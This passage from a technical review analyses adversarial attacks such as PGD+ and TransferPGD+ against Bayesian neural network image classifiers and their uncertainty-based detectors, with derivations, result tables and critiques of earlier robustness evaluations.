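Feng and colleagues chose PGD+ because they found it stronger in practice than both 80 steps of PGD against accuracy and an attack on a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty, but they gave no figures for either comparison. The conditions under which such an advantage is possible can be derived from the two objectives.

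### Errors that still look uncertain

The classification loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so it is the same whether the network puts the remaining probability on one wrong class or splits it between several. The table below has three classes, with the true class first, and the detector rejects any input with an entropy above 0.5.

| Image | Prediction | Classification loss | Entropy | Result |
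|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.11 | 0.39 | Right label, accepted |
| Adversarial A | (0.01, 0.495, 0.495) | 4.6 | 0.74 | Wrong label, rejected |
| Adversarial B | (0.05, 0.93, 0.02) | 3.0 | 0.30 | Wrong label, accepted |

An attack that maximises the classification loss ranks A above B, although only B gets past the detector. Lowering the threshold would not help the defender, because any threshold that rejects B also rejects the clean image.

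More classes allow a wider range of entropies. With ten classes and a probability of 0.01 for the true one, the entropy is 0.06 if a single wrong class has all the remaining probability and 2.23 if the nine wrong classes share it equally. The classification loss is 4.6 in both cases.

A tie like the one in A is unlikely to last in a single network. Gradient ascent on the loss raises the logit of each wrong class in proportion to its probability, so the leading wrong class gets further ahead. This may be why attacks that target only the label often lower uncertainty as a side effect, as BIM-B did in 2017 and plain PGD did in the tests by Feng's group.

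Such a tie can persist in a BNN when its weight samples disagree. Suppose half of them predict (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and the other half (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Each sample is confident, with an entropy of only 0.11, but their average is exactly the prediction in A. Gradient ascent on the logits raises the loss further by moving each sample towards the wrong class it already favours. The loss does not reward agreement between samples, but total uncertainty falls when they agree, so the second stage can improve on the first here.

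### How lowering entropy affects the label

The order of the stages matters because lowering the entropy of a softmax prediction strengthens whichever class already has the highest probability. This follows from the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits, which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive in full in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) gives the same formula for a distribution over a vocabulary.

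A change in the logit zₖ affects the probability of every class j:

∂pⱼ/∂zₖ = pⱼ(1[j = k] − pₖ)

Here 1[j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. Applying this to H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ gives

∂H/∂zₖ = −Σⱼ (log pⱼ + 1) pⱼ (1[j = k] − pₖ)

= −pₖ(log pₖ + 1) + pₖ Σⱼ pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1).

The sum in the last line equals 1 − H, so the result simplifies to

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(log pₖ + H).

A descent step of size η therefore adds η · pₖ(log pₖ + H) to the logit of each class k. For the leading class m, log pₘ is at least the probability-weighted average of log p over the classes, which is −H. So log pₘ + H is at least zero, and the step never lowers the leading class's logit.

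For any other class k, the logit does not rise if log pₖ + H is zero or negative. If log pₖ + H is positive, the logit rises, but m's logit rises at least as much because both factors in the product are at least as large for m. The lead of m over k therefore never shrinks.

The next table shows one step with η = 1. The true class is again listed first, and the two starting predictions differ only in which of the first two classes ranks highest.

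| Before the step | After the step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.517, 0.440, 0.043) | Right label becomes more secure |
| (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | (0.440, 0.517, 0.043) | Wrong label becomes more secure |

The entropy falls from 0.86 to 0.84 in both rows, but only the second change helps an attacker.

This effect is a known problem in test-time adaptation, where methods adjust a network's weights while it is in use, often by lowering the entropy of its predictions on new images. Lin, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View*, state as a lemma that lowering entropy raises the largest probability, and warn that minimum entropy does not mean a good result. When they tested one such method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 78.7% with batches of 20 images, but fell to 10.0%, the level of random guessing,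 with one image at a time.

Huang and colleagues found that when a network mislabelled a corrupted image, the true class often scored only slightly below the top class. Lowering the entropy then suppressed the true class further. Both studies changed the weights, not the images, so their accuracy figures do not predict how well an attack would work. The second stage of PGD+, however, relies on the effect that both studies tried to avoid.

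Lowering entropy can raise the probability of the true class while also widening the wrong class's lead. Suppose the prediction is (0.40, 0.42, 0.18) and the first class is the true one. A step with η = 1 changes the prediction to (0.408, 0.438, 0.155). Both leading classes gain probability from the third, but the wrong one gains more. The classification loss falls slightly, from 0.92 to 0.90. A weighted-sum attack would penalize this fall even though the wrong class's lead has grown, whereas the second stage of PGD+ doesn't use the classification loss.

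### From logits to pixels

The attacker can change only the pixels, and each pixel affects many logits. Take the prediction (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), which is wrong by a small margin because the first class is the true one. Suppose raising one pixel by one unit adds 1 to the first logit, leaves the second unchanged and subtracts 2 from the third. Raising the pixel by 0.2 then changes the prediction to about (0.51, 0.46, 0.03). This lowers the entropy from 0.86 to 0.81, which is the aim of the second stage, but it also makes the classifier predict the correct class again.

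The sign function and the projection can turn a step well away from the direction in which entropy falls fastest. A step that is too long can raise the entropy even when a shorter step in the same direction would lower it.

The argument about the leading class covers a single softmax, whereas a BNN averages several. Suppose one weight sample gives the first class almost all the probability, while another gives it almost none and splits the rest 0.6 to 0.4 between the second and third classes. Their average is about (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with an entropy of 1.03. If the second sample moves to a 0.9 to 0.1 split, the average becomes about (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). The entropy falls to 0.86, but the first class's lead also shrinks, from 0.2 to 0.05. Gradient descent on the samples' logits would cause this shift, because the second sample gives the first class so little probability that the logit for that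 class barely changes. A BNN therefore lacks the guarantee that a single network has, even in logit space.

Arce and colleagues describe PGD+ as a heuristic extension of PGD, which is accurate because there is no proof that the second stage keeps the wrong label.

A fixed step size can also stop the search from settling. Doldo and colleagues observed that PGD often gets caught in a loop on the boundary of the budget, where each step overshoots and the next one returns the image to where it was. If the network is deterministic and the image returns to exactly the same point, the loop repeats for the rest of the run. A BNN draws new weight samples at each step, so an exact loop is less likely, but the image can still jump back and forth around a minimum. How good the final image is then depends on when the run stops.

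The new samples also make each measurement noisy. With few samples, the estimated total uncertainty tends to be too low. Suppose that half of all weight samples give (0.95, 0.05) and the other half (0.05, 0.95), so the true average has an entropy of 0.69. Ten random samples usually won't split evenly, and the average estimate from ten is about 0.65. With 100 samples it is about 0.69. An image that appears just below the detector's threshold during the attack may therefore be above it when the defender uses more samples. The gradient is also biased, in a similar way to the one that Arce and colleagues corrected in their attack. Feng's group found no need to draw more than ten samples per step.

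An attacker can reduce several of these problems by saving the best image of the run. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 attack implementations, some of them of the same attack, and noted that many return the last image even if an earlier one was better. Their benchmark instead records every query to the network and keeps the best adversarial example.

For PGD+, the best image is again the least uncertain mislabelled one. If the classifier mislabels the image after step 62 with an entropy of 0.20, but correctly labels the image after step 80 with an entropy of 0.05, the attacker should keep the image from step 62. The published description of PGD+ doesn't include this rule. A simple version would check the label after every step, starting in the first stage, and would need no extra gradients.

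Noise makes the choice harder because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually below the true value for that image. To compensate, the attacker can shortlist a few images and measure each again with a larger, fresh set of weight samples.

### Why two classes are different

With only two classes, total uncertainty offers the attacker no separate goal once the label is wrong. Let q be the probability of the true class in the averaged prediction. The classification loss is −log q, which rises as q falls. Lin and colleagues give the derivative of the two-class entropy,

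dH/dq = log((1 − q)/q),

which is positive when q is below 0.5. The entropy therefore falls as q falls. Among the mislabelled images within the budget, the one with the highest classification loss is also the one with the lowest entropy. A perfect attack on the label would leave nothing for a second stage to improve.

When q is below 0.5, a step in the second stage of PGD+ is also identical to another step of ordinary PGD with the same step size and weight samples. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is −∇q/q, and the gradient of the entropy is log((1 − q)/q) · ∇q, so raising the loss and lowering the entropy both mean moving against ∇q. PGD uses only the signs of the gradients, so their different lengths have no effect.

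Any advantage of PGD+ over 80 steps of PGD on a two-class task must therefore come from how the attacker runs the search. For example, the stages could use different step sizes, or the first stage could attack an easier version of the network. Rounding errors could also matter when a gradient is close to zero. If the label is still correct after the first stage, PGD+ does worse, because the two objectives then point in opposite directions.

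The result applies only to total uncertainty. If every weight sample gives the true class a probability of 0.3, the mutual information is zero. If half the samples give it 0.05 and the other half 0.55, the average is still 0.3, so the classification loss and the total uncertainty are the same, but the mutual information is 0.17. If the detector uses mutual information, an attacker can lower it by making the samples agree, even with two classes.

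With three or more classes, the two objectives can rank images differently even under total uncertainty, as A and B showed. MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 all have ten classes, so it was possible for PGD+ to improve on plain PGD on these datasets.

### TransferPGD+

Feng and colleagues also built a variant called TransferPGD+ to attack the dropout network that Smith and Gal had trained on photographs of cats and dogs. When they ran 40 steps of PGD on this network, they saw the gradients shrink, which can stall the search or make the signs of the steps unreliable.

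TransferPGD+ avoids this in its first stage by turning dropout off. The network then gives the same prediction each time it sees an image, and the attacker searches for an image that fools it. In the second stage, the attacker turns dropout back on and takes 40 steps to lower the network's uncertainty, with ten samples per step. The L-infinity budget was 10/255, and the attack again used the predicted label.

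The method depends on transfer, meaning that an image that fools the network without dropout must also fool the same network's averaged prediction with dropout. TransferPGD+ lowered the network's accuracy to 2%, so the transfer must have worked for most images. Feng's group reported that the attack also fooled the detector.

Because this task has only two classes, the result is weak evidence that a separate uncertainty objective is useful. If the second stage lowered total uncertainty, continuing to attack the dropout network's label would have moved the input in the same direction. Any gain over PGD more likely came from the first stage, which gave the attack a better starting point.

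### Attacking a detector that has no gradient

The second stage of PGD+ needs the gradient of the detector's score. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) presents a detector with no useful gradient and tests it with two staged attacks. The detector works on a residual network, in which each block computes a change and adds it to its input. The paper treats an image's path through the blocks as a movement through space. For each block, the detector measures the length of the change and its cosine similarity to a fixed vector. A random forest, a collection of decision trees, then uses these measurements to classify the image as clean or adversarial. The output of a decision tree changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

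Both attacks began with Carlini and Wagner adversarial images that the network mislabelled but the detector detected. The attacker had full access to the CIFAR-10 network both times.

In the first attack, the attacker could see only whether the detector raised an alarm. Karkar and colleagues treated the network and the detector as one system that returns either a label or "detected". They then ran HopSkipJump, which submits images and observes the answers, for 50 iterations with a limit of 10,000 evaluations. It started from the detected image and searched for a nearby one that the system would give the same wrong label. An image counted as a success only if it passed the detector and kept that label, so the search, unlike PGD+, could not end by restoring the correct label.

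The second attack also used knowledge of the measurements, and had two steps:

1. Run HopSkipJump on the detector alone, starting from the measurements of the detected image, to find a set of measurements z* that the random forest accepts.
2. Starting from the detected image, use a gradient-based method to minimise −L(x′, y) + c₁‖D(x′) − z*‖ + c₂‖x′ − x‖.

L is the classification loss for the true label y, D(x′) gives the measurements for the altered image, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights. The random forest is not differentiable, but the measurements are, so the attacker can use gradient descent to move them toward z*. Karkar's group modelled this attack on Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density. Neither attack sets a fixed limit on the size of the change.

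The group measured how often each attack made a detected image escape detection while still fooling the network. They tested an ordinary network and one trained to move its inputs as little as possible between layers, a method meant to make adversarial images easier to detect. They also ran the first attack against the Mahalanobis detector, an earlier method that compares a network's activations with a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data.

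| Attack | Detector | Ordinary network | Network with extra training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Karkar | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| Queries only | Mahalanobis | 25.7% | 12.9% |
| Queries, then gradients | Karkar | Not reported | 14% |

On the network with the extra objective, adding gradients to the attack raised its success rate from 6.8% to 14%. Karkar and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks do not easily get around their detector and that its detection rate falls to 85% at worst. That figure fits the second attack on the network with the extra objective. On the ordinary network, the detector had caught 98.6% of the successful Carlini and Wagner examples, and losing 16.5% of those leaves about 82%, which is below 85%.

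These success rates may be low more because the attacks are weak than because the detector is strong. Karkar's group acknowledged that an attacker could use a method designed for random forests, or replace the classification loss with the one from the Carlini and Wagner attack. The second attack also aims for one set of measurements, z*, although the random forest accepts many others. There may be no image near the original that produces z*, even if another nearby image would pass the detector.

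## 2024, what PGD+ did to Bayesian detectors and to earlier claims

Feng and colleagues developed PGD+ to test several research groups' claim that Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) resist adversarial attacks without any special training. Some of those groups had reported that BNNs keep most of their accuracy under attack, and others that a BNN's uncertainty can be used to detect adversarial examples. Feng's group trained its own networks to test both claims and checked the code behind the earlier results.

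### Networks, budgets and surviving labels

The group compared HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, PSVI and FSVI on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The main detection results come from a four-layer convolutional network on the first two datasets and from ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. There are no CIFAR-10 results for HMC because it takes too much computation to run on a network as large as ResNet-18. The L-infinity budgets of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 are common in robustness research, partly because ordinary networks misclassify almost everything at those sizes.

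The Bayesian networks turned out to be about as easy to fool as ordinary ones. The figures below are the percentages of correct labels.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.26 | 21.44 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.34 | 37.18 | 1.10 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 92.33 | 32.79 | 6.73 |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 92.27 | 34.73 | 8.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 93.48 | 43.85 | 5.18 |
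| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.46 | 23.95 | 4.74 |

Each network's accuracy after PGD is close to its error rate on clean images. The HMC network mislabelled 7.67% of clean FashionMNIST images and correctly labelled 6.73% of attacked ones. One would expect this if plain PGD, like PGD+, used the predicted label instead of the true one. Feng's group had not tuned the attacks to reduce accuracy to zero but believed this was possible.

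Because the system mislabeled nearly every attacked image, it could protect its users only by rejecting those images. The group tested this on sets of half clean and half attacked images, rejecting the inputs with the highest total uncertainty. As a control, it replaced the attacked half with images that had random noise of a similar size. Average selective accuracy stayed at or above 97.9% in every control test, so noise alone did not disrupt the system.

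### Average selective accuracy and its limits

Average selective accuracy (ASA) averages the accuracy on accepted inputs over the 100 whole-number rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Rejecting inputs at random leaves accuracy the same at every rate. If half the test inputs are attacked, and the classifier mislabels all of the attacked inputs and none of the clean ones, random rejection therefore gives an ASA of 50%.

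The best and worst possible scores on such a set follow from counting the correct labels that remain. Let r be the share of inputs rejected. A perfect detector rejects attacked images first, so the correct half of the set stays whole while the number of accepted inputs shrinks. Its accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r) until r reaches 0.5, and 1 afterwards. The worst detector rejects the clean images first. Its accuracy is (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) until r reaches 0.5, and 0 afterwards. The areas under the two curves are

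best: 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 = 0.847

worst: 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 = 0.153

Feng's group gave the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be right if both curves were straight lines up to r = 0.5. The curves bend because the number of accepted inputs also changes. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, a perfect detector that has rejected 50 attacked ones is right on 100 of the remaining 150, or 66.7%, compared with 75% on a straight line. Averaging over the 100 rejection rates, instead of taking the exact area, changes the limits slightly, to 84.4% and 15.6%.

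The difference of about three points matters because several of the group's attacks on unfamiliar images, described below, ended with an ASA between 15.1% and 15.5%. The detector appears to keep a little of its value after those attacks if the limit is taken to be 12.5%, but it keeps none when the exact limit is used.

Both limits assume that every attacked image is misclassified. The FSVI network still classified 41.94% of the MNIST images correctly under FGSM, and the ASA was 88.53%, above the supposed maximum.

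### PGD against PGD+

The next table gives the ASA of each detector in percent. A lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ | Change from PGD to PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.67 | 63.16 | 60.16 | −3.00 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.33 | 24.58 | 27.33 | +2.75 |
| MNIST | PSVI | 74.98 | 35.28 | 20.28 | −15.00 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 88.53 | 38.79 | 17.52 | −21.27 |
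| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.22 | 47.73 | 41.30 | −6.43 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.31 | 31.92 | 28.89 | −3.03 |
| FashionMNIST | PSVI | 62.03 | 30.68 | 24.92 | −5.76 |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 69.59 | 30.94 | 24.17 | −6.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 76.97 | 22.85 | 19.73 | −3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 82.38 | 19.78 | 19.89 | +0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 85.16 | 20.82 | 20.09 | −0.73 |

PGD+ lowered the ASA in nine of the eleven cases. The difference was large on MNIST with the two variational methods, PSVI and FSVI, and modest in most other cases.

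Plain PGD accounted for most of the drop below random rejection. The average over the eleven cases was 33.3% under PGD and 27.7% under PGD+, compared with 50% for random rejection. Although PGD's objective contains no term for uncertainty, the system did worse under PGD than random rejection in ten of the eleven cases.

On CIFAR-10, a second stage could improve on PGD very little. If a fraction *a* of the attacked images keeps the right label, and those images are about as certain as the other attacked ones, the lowest possible ASA rises to roughly 0.153 + 0.847*a*. PGD left 5.25% of the labels correct on the PSVI network, which gives a floor of 19.8%. The measured ASA was 19.78% for PGD and 19.89% for PGD+. On the FSVI network for MNIST, by contrast, the same formula gives a floor of 15.8%, and the ASA under PGD was 23 percentage points higher.

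The one clear rise, on MNIST with dropout, is harder to explain. The second stage may have restored some correct labels, since PGD+ does not prevent this. Checking would require the network's accuracy under PGD+, but Feng's group published accuracy only for FGSM and plain PGD. The spread over repeated runs, ±1.21 for PGD and ±1.78 for PGD+, is also large compared with the rise of 2.75.

The group reported a second measure, the average negative log-likelihood. It averages the loss −log p(y | x) over the accepted inputs at each rejection rate and then over the rates, so errors made with higher confidence count for more. These results also cover ResNet-18 on MNIST and FashionMNIST. PGD+ raised the average negative log-likelihood in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was again dropout on MNIST with the small network, where it fell from 10.42 to 10.03.

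All these comparisons give PGD 40 steps and PGD+ 80, so they are not a fair test of the two designs. Without results for PGD at 80 steps, it is unclear how much of the 21-point fall on MNIST came from the new objective and how much from the 40 extra steps.

### The result for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC on MNIST was the only combination that still beat random rejection under PGD+. Its ASA of 60.16% is a little under a third of the way from random rejection to perfect detection. The errors it failed to reject were also less confident. The average negative log-likelihood was 4.45, compared with 10.03 to 10.84 for the other three methods on the same dataset and network.

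HMC approximates the posterior more faithfully than the other methods, so Feng's group concluded that a better posterior may give a better detector. On FashionMNIST, HMC again had the highest ASA, but at 41.30% it was worse than random.

The comparison has a weakness, however. To save memory, the group trained the HMC network for MNIST on only 10,000 of the 60,000 standard training images. A network that has seen less data should be less certain about its weights, which could keep its uncertainty high under attack regardless of how good the approximation is. It is also unclear which network the group tested, because the appendix puts the HMC network's accuracy at around 96%, while the main results give 99.26%.

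The group also wrote that FSVI, the most recent of the approximate methods, resisted strong attacks better than PSVI and dropout on ResNet-18. The CIFAR-10 figures hardly support this. Under PGD+, FSVI scored 20.09%, PSVI 19.89% and dropout 19.73%, and these differences are much smaller than the ±1.51 spread for PSVI alone.

### Attacking uncertainty alone on unfamiliar images

Feng's group also tested how well BNNs recognise out-of-distribution inputs, a common use of these networks that the group calls semantic shift detection. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, such as MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothes for a network trained on digits.

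Any label for an unfamiliar image is an error, so the attack only had to lower total uncertainty. The group ran 40 steps of PGD and altered only the unfamiliar images. The table shows the ASA before and after the attack.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | HMC | Dropout | PSVI | FSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 83.92 → 47.16 | 83.88 → 20.01 | 83.92 → 18.03 | 84.10 → 15.45 |
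| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 77.57 → 45.14 | 77.14 → 21.40 | 75.26 → 16.81 | 76.75 → 15.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Not run | 77.51 → 15.31 | 79.16 → 15.33 | 80.54 → 15.24 |

The detectors on MNIST were almost perfect before the attack. Afterwards, most rejected nearly all the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. Zeng's and Kopetzki's groups had already shown that attackers could do this to deep ensembles and to networks that return a Dirichlet distribution. Feng's group extended the result to BNNs. The BNN trained with HMC again did best under attack, but it still did worse than random rejection.

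In ten of the eleven cases, the ASA ended lower in this test than it had under PGD+ on adversarial examples. Here the attacker could use the whole budget on uncertainty, and no attacked image could end up with a correct label. But the two tests altered different images, so the gap does not measure how much the attack weakens when it must also cause the error.

Feng's group described FGSM as too weak to reverse the ranking in this test. That holds for CIFAR-10, where the ASA stayed above 72%, but in four of the other eight cases FGSM's single step pushed the ASA below 50%. The lowest was 28.94%, for FSVI on FashionMNIST.

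### Smith and Gal's detector after correction

These results conflict with earlier reports of robust BNNs, and Feng's group looked for the reason in the published code. In 2018, Smith and Gal had reported that mutual information separated adversarial photographs of cats and dogs from legitimate ones with an AUC of about 0.7. Feng's group found three errors in Smith and Gal's code.

One error concerned batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and in normal use it should switch to fixed values. Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode and processed the clean, noisy and adversarial images separately, so it rescaled the activations for each kind of image using that kind's own statistics. This could have helped the detector tell them apart.

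In another error, the code clipped the noisy images' pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, although the images were on a scale of 0 to 255. Almost every value became 0 or 1, which made the noisy images look much alike, and the network's model uncertainty about them was very low.

Because the noisy images counted as legitimate, this error could make a poor detector look useful. If half the legitimate images were noisy, and every noisy image had lower mutual information than any adversarial image, the detector would have an AUC of 1 on that half. An overall AUC of 0.70 would then mean an AUC of 0.40 on the clean half, which is worse than guessing.

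The third error was a double softmax. A BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. Standard attack software expects logits and applies softmax again. With ten classes, a true-class probability of 1 becomes 0.23 and a probability of 0 becomes about 0.09. The loss can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, and its gradient is less useful for guiding the attack.

Feng's group lists this as a fault that weakened the attacks on Smith and Gal's detector, but it probably mattered less there than elsewhere. With two classes, both the correct loss and the flattened one rise whenever the true class's probability falls. Their gradients therefore point the same way, and an attack that uses only the gradient's signs takes the same step with either loss, barring rounding errors. The faults in batch normalisation and clipping are more likely to explain the good AUC.

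With the errors fixed, the detector's selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as it rejected more images. It did no better with mutual information than with total uncertainty, even against a ten-step attack that aimed only at the label. The stronger TransferPGD+ also fooled it. The group published these results as selective accuracy curves and gave no corrected AUC to compare with the original 0.7. Smith and Gal had themselves written that they did not consider dropout alone a very convincing defence.

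### The claim that gradients cancel

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) made the most influential claim of robustness and gave a mathematical argument for it. The paper considers a very large BNN with unlimited training data, which fits every point on the data manifold perfectly. The loss is zero all along the manifold, so its gradient can only point away from the manifold. For each set of weights with gradient v in such a direction, another set fits the data equally well and has gradient −v. If the posterior gives both sets the same probability, their gradients cancel, and an attacker who averages over the posterior finds a gradient of zero.

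*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks whose data lie on a flat surface. It also measured the effect in a small regression problem with two inputs. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient pointing off the data surface was 0.013 for the best HMC network and 0.123 for one with ordinary training.

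Carbone's group acknowledged that a small gradient does not by itself stop FGSM or PGD, because both use only the gradient's sign. The theorem also applies only to points on the manifold, and a random starting point within the attack's perturbation budget is usually off it.

Carbone's group therefore tested the idea on trained networks. It reported that the HMC network correctly labelled 97.0% of 500 MNIST images under a 15-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1. But random noise, which moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 without using any gradient, lowered accuracy to 85.0%. Random noise also lowered accuracy more than PGD did on both FashionMNIST networks.

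Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished and the networks were safe from gradient attacks. It is also a sign that the test failed, because the random attack found errors within the budget that PGD had missed. The network's true accuracy under the worst change of that size must therefore have been below 97.0%.

Feng's group found three causes in the code:

- The attack averaged the gradients of separate weight samples instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.
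- The code applied the softmax function twice.
- The logits were so large that many gradients came out as exactly zero. If the true class leads by 200, the probability of the other class is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as 0.

To avoid the last problem, the group divided the logits by 100 while searching for adversarial examples. This reduces a lead of 200 to 2, which makes the gradient usable again. The group then tested the resulting images on the original network, so the division could not create false successes.

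The next table compares the results on MNIST, including those from a revision that Bortolussi's group made in early 2024.

| Test | Method | Budget | PGD steps | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues | HMC | 0.1 | 15 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | HMC | 0.3 | 40 | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| Bortolussi and colleagues | HMC | 0.1 | 15 | 87.6% | 86.4% |
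| Carbone and colleagues | PSVI | 0.1 | 15 | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | PSVI | 0.3 | 40 | 51.45% | 0.07% |
| Bortolussi and colleagues | PSVI | 0.1 | 15 | 62.3% | 50.8% |

Feng's group printed accuracies of 97.0% and 2.19% next to each other, but the two figures come from tests with different settings. The second test used corrected code, a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.1, and more steps. It shows that the network is not robust at 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST. It does not show how far accuracy would have fallen at 0.1 if only the code had been corrected.

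### Zhang's regularised network

Zhang, Hua and colleagues proposed in 2021 adding a penalty during training to make BNNs more robust. The attack in their evaluation computed its gradient from a single randomly chosen weight sample, although the prediction averages many. It also used a step size of at least 10,000 for pixels that could move by no more than 0.3. Each step therefore moved every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range, so the attack could not make small adjustments.

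Feng's group trained a network with Zhang's code and repeated the evaluation on MNIST after correcting both faults and a double softmax. At a budget of 0.16, where Zhang's group had reported the largest benefit, accuracy under 15 steps of PGD fell from 11.38% to 4.22%. At 0.3, it fell from 3.64% to 0.04%. The network was not very robust even in the original test.

Feng's group found the same mistakes, averaged gradients and a double softmax, in code that Wicker and colleagues published in 2021 for training BNNs on adversarial examples. The group estimated that these mistakes had inflated the accuracy of an HMC network on FashionMNIST from about 6% to 40%.

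Simple checks would have exposed most of these errors. Feng's group recommends watching the gradients, which should never shrink to zero while the attack is targeting accuracy, and enlarging the budget until the network fails. If the network still seems robust, the tester should fix a few weight samples and attack them as an ordinary network.

### Limits and replies

Feng's group noted that its HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the robustness of a large BNN with an accurate posterior remains unknown. The group suggested that others test attackers who cannot see the posterior. It also called for tests of detection at perturbation sizes other than the standard ones it used.

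The group did test accuracy at smaller budgets. The results varied widely with the random seed and training settings, and BNNs had no marked advantage over ordinary networks. In a 2021 thesis, Arno Blaas had similarly found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

Bortolussi and colleagues found otherwise in their revised tests. At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, their HMC network kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, while the same design with ordinary training kept 33.4%. The two groups used different networks, which may explain part of the conflict. The attack is another likely cause, because Bortolussi's group still averaged gradients over weight samples.

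Bortolussi's group also tried ZOO, an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients because it estimates them from how the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The BNNs again did better than ordinary networks. This is useful extra evidence, but ZOO could have the same numerical problem. If a network's output is so extreme that a small change to a pixel leaves the stored probabilities unchanged, the estimated gradient is also zero.

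Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) maintain in the final journal version, which appeared online in April 2024, that BNNs can be both accurate and robust. The paper is the closest thing to a published reply, although its survey of related work does not discuss the errors that Feng's group found. They agree with Feng's group about detection, writing that well-designed attacks easily fool methods that flag adversarial examples by a BNN's uncertainty.

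Arce and colleagues, who later designed their own attacks on Bayesian models, accept Feng's finding that these models are not guaranteed to be robust. They say the vulnerability of Bayesian methods is still subject to "foundational debates".

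## 2024 to 2026, how to compare the strength of attack designs

Feng's group gave PGD+ twice as many steps as PGD, which made the comparison uneven. Comparing the strength of two attack designs requires giving both the same resources and counting how often each gets a wrong label past the detector.

### The same budget, starting points and computing time

Both attacks should start from the same images and use the same norm and perturbation budget. If one gets several random starting points, the other should too.

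The results in *Learning to Verify* suggest that unequal attack budgets can look like a difference in design. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check a classifier's labels, and their detector rejects an image if this network gives the classifier's label too little probability. They attacked the detector with PGD, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and with a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that allowed L2 changes of up to 3.0. Both attacks took the detector into account. The last two columns show the share of successful adversarial images that the detector accepted.

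| Dataset | Largest L2 change at 8/255 | PGD | Carlini and Wagner, L2 up to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 1.74 | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 5.22 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, every change PGD could make was also within the L2 limit, and the Carlini and Wagner attack did far better. STL-10 images are larger, at 96 × 96 pixels in their original size, so the L-infinity budget allowed a greater L2 distance, and PGD did better. The Carlini and Wagner attack also had 160 steps, compared with 80 for PGD. The results may reflect these settings more than the attacks.

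Computing time is easiest to count in gradient evaluations, where each evaluation is one forward and backward pass with one weight sample. PGD+ takes 80 steps with ten weight samples, or 800 evaluations per image. A weighted-sum attack with the same steps and samples also needs 800, because the classification loss and the total uncertainty come from the same averaged prediction and can share a backward pass. However, the attacker rarely knows the right λ in advance, and trying six values takes 4,800 evaluations per image.

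Tuning λ on a small set of images takes far fewer evaluations than trying six values on every image and keeping the best result. Trying six values on 200 images takes 960,000 evaluations, and attacking 10,000 other images with the best value takes 8 million, so tuning adds 12%. Keeping the best of six results takes 4,800 evaluations per image. If the attacker does that, PGD+ should also get 4,800 per image, which it could use for random restarts or for trying different lengths for its two stages. PGD+ has no λ, but someone still has to choose its step size and the point at which it switches objectives.

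With a fixed amount of computing time, using more weight samples per step leaves time for fewer steps. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran PGD for five steps with one restart. They estimated that, with 100 weight samples per step, this took as much computation as 1,000 steps on an ordinary network. Each run still had only five chances to change direction. With ten samples per step, which Feng's group found sufficient, the same computation would allow 100 steps.

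### Wrong and accepted at the same time

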